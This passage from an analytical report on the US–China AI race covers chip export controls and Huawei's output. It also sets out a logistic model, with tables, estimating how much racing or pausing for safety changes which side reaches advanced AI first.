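But a large market share can still mean few chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months but admits it can't meet demand.

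Memory is one of the main obstacles. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory but hasn't said who makes it. In 2025, IFP found that every Huawei AI chip that analysts had taken apart contained processors from Taiwan and memory from Korea. Estimates suggested that 5% to 20% of Huawei's chips worked, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's.

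If Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, selling Nvidia chips to China would take few sales from it in the next year or two. IFP adds that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips whenever it likes by banning American ones from important industries. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, thezvi likewise expects China to make as many Huawei chips as it can, whatever America sells. China's chip fund was growing quickly before the broad controls of 2022, which supports that view.

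The objection is stronger over a longer period. Money that Chinese customers spend on Huawei's chips now can pay for factories that open in the 2030s. Those factories will still need machines that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light, and Chinese companies have no share of the market for the kind that advanced chips require. The Dutch company ASML sold its first such machine in 2003, and the technology took another 15 years to reach the standard AI chips need. IFP therefore recommends tighter controls on these machines as well as on chips. Controls will probably help America if advanced AI arrives within a few years, but they could help much less, or even backfire, if it takes 15 years.

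Another objection is that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Alexander replies that researchers in both countries are already trying as hard as they can to improve efficiency, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. The second claim looks doubtful given how little compute Kimi K2.5 needed, though copying may explain much of that.

Some people favor selling chips to China so that it doesn't panic about a growing American lead and work harder to catch up. Alexander points out that anyone who wants to keep the lead small for that reason can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the lead.

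### Spending a lead on caution

A side well ahead can also use some of its lead to slow down. It could pause development of its most capable model for a few months, study the model's behavior, improve its safeguards, and resume before its rival catches up. Krishnan allows that going six months slower might be fine if America has a lasting tenfold advantage in compute.

Extra speed raises the leading side's chance of reaching advanced AI first by an amount that depends on the length of its lead. These figures assume a spread of four and a half months and a rival that keeps its usual pace.

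| Lead at the start (months) | Chance if the leader spends nothing | If it spends three months | If it spends six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79% | 66% | 50% |
| 12 | 94% | 88% | 79% |
| 18 | 98% | 97% | 94% |

A three-month pause for caution lowers a side's chance of reaching advanced AI first by less than two percentage points if it is 18 months ahead, and by about 13 points if it is six months ahead. If the rival depends on copying the leader, the pause slows the rival too. With a pass-through of 0.6, meaning that each month the leader pauses delays the rival by 0.6 months, a three-month pause shortens a six-month lead by a little over one month, and the leader's chance falls only to 74%.

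The leader has to know roughly how far ahead it is. Suppose its best estimate is six months, with a standard deviation of nearly three months to allow for errors in the scores and for models the rival hasn't released. There is then about a one-in-seven chance that the true lead is under three months, in which case a three-month pause would put the leader behind.

This is a good reason for a smaller or more gradual pause, but it doesn't rule one out. The spread already includes uncertainty about the present lead, which is as likely to be larger than the leader thinks as smaller. The leader can also pause for a month at a time and resume if the rival gets close. How well that works depends on how quickly it learns of the rival's progress. If the news takes three months to arrive, a rival that doubled its pace could gain three months unseen, so a leader six months ahead should treat only about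 three months of its lead as safe to give up.

The leader also has to stop at the right time. If it stops too early, it uses up its lead studying models too weak for it to learn much about the dangerous ones. If it waits too long, it may already have built a system it can't control. Timing gets harder as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every two months, a company that stops one month late has a model about 40% more capable than it intended.

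No single American company has a six-month lead that it could give up by slowing down. A company one month ahead of its closest competitor, with a spread of three months, has a 58% chance of beating it. If the leading company alone paused for three months, that chance would fall to 34%, even if both companies stayed well ahead of China. America could use its national lead to slow down only if its main companies did so together, which would require a government rule or an agreement they trusted.

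A country can lengthen its lead by racing or by slowing its rival, and the choice affects when advanced AI arrives. Suppose America would get there at month 36 and China at month 42. If America races and the pass-through is 0.6, China speeds up by 0.6 months for every month America saves, so America has to save seven and a half months to lengthen its lead by three. It can then use those three months for caution and arrive at month 31.5, still six months ahead. If chip controls instead delay China by three months, America can use the same three months for caution and arrive at month 39 with the same lead, seven and a half months later than if it had raced.

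## A worked estimate under four sets of assumptions

Four numbers determine how much extra speed helps: the present lead (Δ), the spread (σ), the months a side saves by racing (a) and the pass-through (k). When a side saves a months, its rival saves k times as many, so the lead grows by a(1 − k). The side's chance of arriving first then changes by

P(Δ + a(1 − k)) − P(Δ)

where P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/σ)) is the logistic curve that turns a lead into a probability.

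The formula is this report's own simplification. A single number, k, covers everything the rival gains from working harder, copying methods, hiring staff and stealing weights. The curve also has limits that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in their own model: there are two players, each decides once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. The formula therefore leaves out third competitors and changes of plan, and it treats losing by a week the same as losing by a year.

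### Four cases

The preferred side saves six months in each of these cases, and the spread is six months.

| Case | Lead before (months) | k | Preferred side arrives sooner by | Rival arrives sooner by | Lead after (months) | Chance of arriving first | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level start, little pass-through | 0 | 0.2 | 6 months | 1.2 months | 4.8 | 50% to 69% | +19 |
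| Six-month lead, heavy pass-through | 6 | 0.8 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 7.2 | 73% to 77% | +4 |
| Two-year lead | 24 | 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 27 | 98.2% to 98.9% | +0.7 |
| Provoked rival | 6 | 1.2 | 6 months | 7.2 months | 4.8 | 73% to 69% | −4 |

The side with a two-year lead extends it by three months, more than twice as much as the side with a six-month lead and heavy pass-through. Its chance of arriving first still rises less, because that chance was already above 98%, leaving less than two percentage points to gain. If the United States had a 24-month lead, the top of the 12-to-24-month range Anthropic hopes for, going faster would hardly change who arrives first. With a 12-month lead, saving six months at a pass-through of 0.5 would add about four percentage points.

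Racing lowers a side's chance only when k is above one, regardless of the lead and the spread. This requires the rival either to have been holding back a lot, or to both copy most of the leader's advances and work much harder in response.

### Which input matters most

This table shows the change in the leader's chance, in percentage points, when the lead and the saving are both six months.

| Pass-through | σ = 3 | σ = 4.5 | σ = 6 | σ = 12 |
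|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | +10 | +14 | +15 | +11 |
| k = 0.4 | +8 | +10 | +10 | +7 |
| k = 0.8 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +2 |
| k = 1.2 | −5 | −5 | −4 | −2 |

The pass-through matters much more than the spread here. Raising k from 0 to 0.8 removes most of the gain at any spread, while doubling the spread from three months to six never changes the result by more than about five points. A wider spread makes each month matter less, but it also lowers the leader's chance of winning, so there is more to gain. With a six-month lead, these two effects largely cancel.

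The spread matters more when the sides are level, because the chance then starts at 50% whatever the spread. With k at 0.2, saving six months adds 33 percentage points if the spread, σ, is three months, 19 if it is six, and 10 if it is 12. So a company in a close contest needs a good estimate of the spread, while the United States mainly needs to know how much of its progress reaches China.

### The estimate for countries

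The case with a six-month lead and heavy pass-through fits the United States and China best, though its k of 0.8 is probably somewhat too high. The range was 0 to 0.3 for China's replies and 0.4 to 0.8 for copying. The two effects overlap, because a laboratory that can soon copy an advance gains little by hurrying to find it independently, so a combined range of 0.4 to 0.9 seems fair, with 0.6 as a middle value.

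With a six-month lead, a spread of four and a half months and a pass-through of 0.6, saving six months raises America's chance of arriving first by about seven and a half points, from 79% to 87%. It also brings China's arrival forward by 3.6 months. In about 12 races out of 13, the time saved would change the arrival dates but not the winner.

With the other inputs at their middle values, raising the pass-through from 0.4 to 0.9 reduces the gain from 10 percentage points to 2, and lengthening the lead from three months to nine reduces it from 11 points to 5. Varying the spread from three to six months keeps the gain between 6 and 7.5 points. If all three inputs take the values most favourable to racing within their plausible ranges, the gain is about 17 points, and if all three take the least favourable values, it is about 1 point.

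Distillation could determine where the pass-through, k, falls in its range. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies are using distillation to close the gap. If they are, k is probably near 0.8 for models on sale, and six months of extra American speed would add only about four points. The claim therefore supports the export controls that Anthropic wants better than it supports going faster.

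The provoked-rival case is unlikely while China is short of chips. Even the tops of the ranges for replies and copying add up to a k of only 1.1, which would lower America's chance by about two points. A k above one is easier to imagine in a race that lasts five years or more.

### The estimate for companies

The leading American companies are closest to the case with a level start and little pass-through. OpenAI and Anthropic had followed almost the same path on Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01. But a single company would struggle to save six months.

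In Gan's model of the 18-month takeoff period, a laboratory that starts with half its compute in research saves only about three days by moving another percentage point of its compute there. By his equation, saving six months would take 3.3 times as much research compute, or about 1.7 times all the compute the laboratory has, so it would need more chips or better methods.

A saving of three months is more realistic. If the spread is also three months and the rival gains 20% of the time saved, a company that starts level with its rival raises its chance from 50% to 69%. The result is the same as with six months saved and a spread of six, because the formula depends only on a side's lead divided by the spread.

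If copying and hiring raise the pass-through to 0.6, the company gains 10 percentage points instead of 19. Against two rivals level with it, its chance rises from 33% to 53% with a pass-through of 0.2, or to 43% with a pass-through of 0.6.

A single company therefore gets much better odds from a smaller saving than the United States gets from a larger one. But if all three save three months, each is back at 33%.

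### Errors that change the answer

Most mistakes in estimating the value of speed amount to putting the wrong number into the formula. This table uses the middle values for the United States except where a row lists a different value. With the middle values, the correct gain is 7.5 percentage points.

| Error | What goes into the formula | Correct gain (points) | Gain it gives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
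| Treating the rival as standing still | k = 0 instead of 0.6 | 7.5 | 14 |
| Comparing racing with a one-year pause instead of ordinary competition | A starting lead of 1.2 months instead of 6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Assuming that twice the research compute halves an 18-month wait | a = 9 instead of 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Judging the lead by a test that flatters the follower | Δ = 1.5 instead of 6 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Keeping k at 0.5 for a saving of a year when the rival can copy anything within nine months | A final lead of 12 months instead of 9 | 9 | 14 |
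| Applying the usual pass-through to an advance that stays secret | k = 0.6 instead of 0 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Counting doubt about when advanced AI will arrive as doubt about the gap | σ = 24 instead of 4.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Turning a tenfold advantage in compute into an 18-month lead | Δ = 18 instead of 6 | 7.5 | Under 1 |

Comparing racing with a pause produces the largest error. If America stopped for a year and China lost 60% of that time too, America's lead would shrink from six months to just over one. Compared with that pause, racing appears to raise America's chance of reaching advanced AI first by 30 percentage points, but ordinary competition would have produced three-quarters of that gain.

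Assuming that the rival does not respond, as the mistaken firm in Fudenberg and Koh does, nearly doubles the estimate for the United States. If k were actually 0.8, this assumption would more than triple it.

An error in the assumed lead can make the estimate too high or too low. Using a preliminary score, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Both ranges measure the time since American models reached K3's level. scaling01 also projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would take 8.5 to 9 months to match Claude Mythos Preview. Saving six months adds 12 points if the lead is 1.5 months, but only five if it is 8.6 months.

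Estimating the lead from how quickly a rival matches one chosen model can be just as misleading. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. But it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Taking the 93 days as the whole lead would raise the estimated gain from 7.5 percentage points to 11.

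An estimate will also be too high if it wrongly assumes that every month of lead gained now will last until the finish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Durable Lead Assumption". It notes that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, yet no durable gap in capability followed. If half of the extra lead fades before the finish, the 7.5-point gain falls to about four points.

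Leaving out the growth of leads can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose self-improvement doubles every lead before the finish but leaves the spread unchanged. With a pass-through of 0.6, a side that starts level and saves six months gains 24 percentage points instead of 13. A side that starts six months ahead gains four points instead of 7.5, because the doubling already gives it a 94% chance without any extra speed.

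A single value of k is only an approximation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. The follower learns more as the lead grows, so the pass-through tends to rise. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it.

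In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. The pass-through is 0.5 rather than 0.81, because a year's halt reduces the leader's lead by six months. The follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

That figure is only as reliable as the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time, both of which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the same follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so a pause that looks safe against a rival short of chips could lose the lead to one with plenty.
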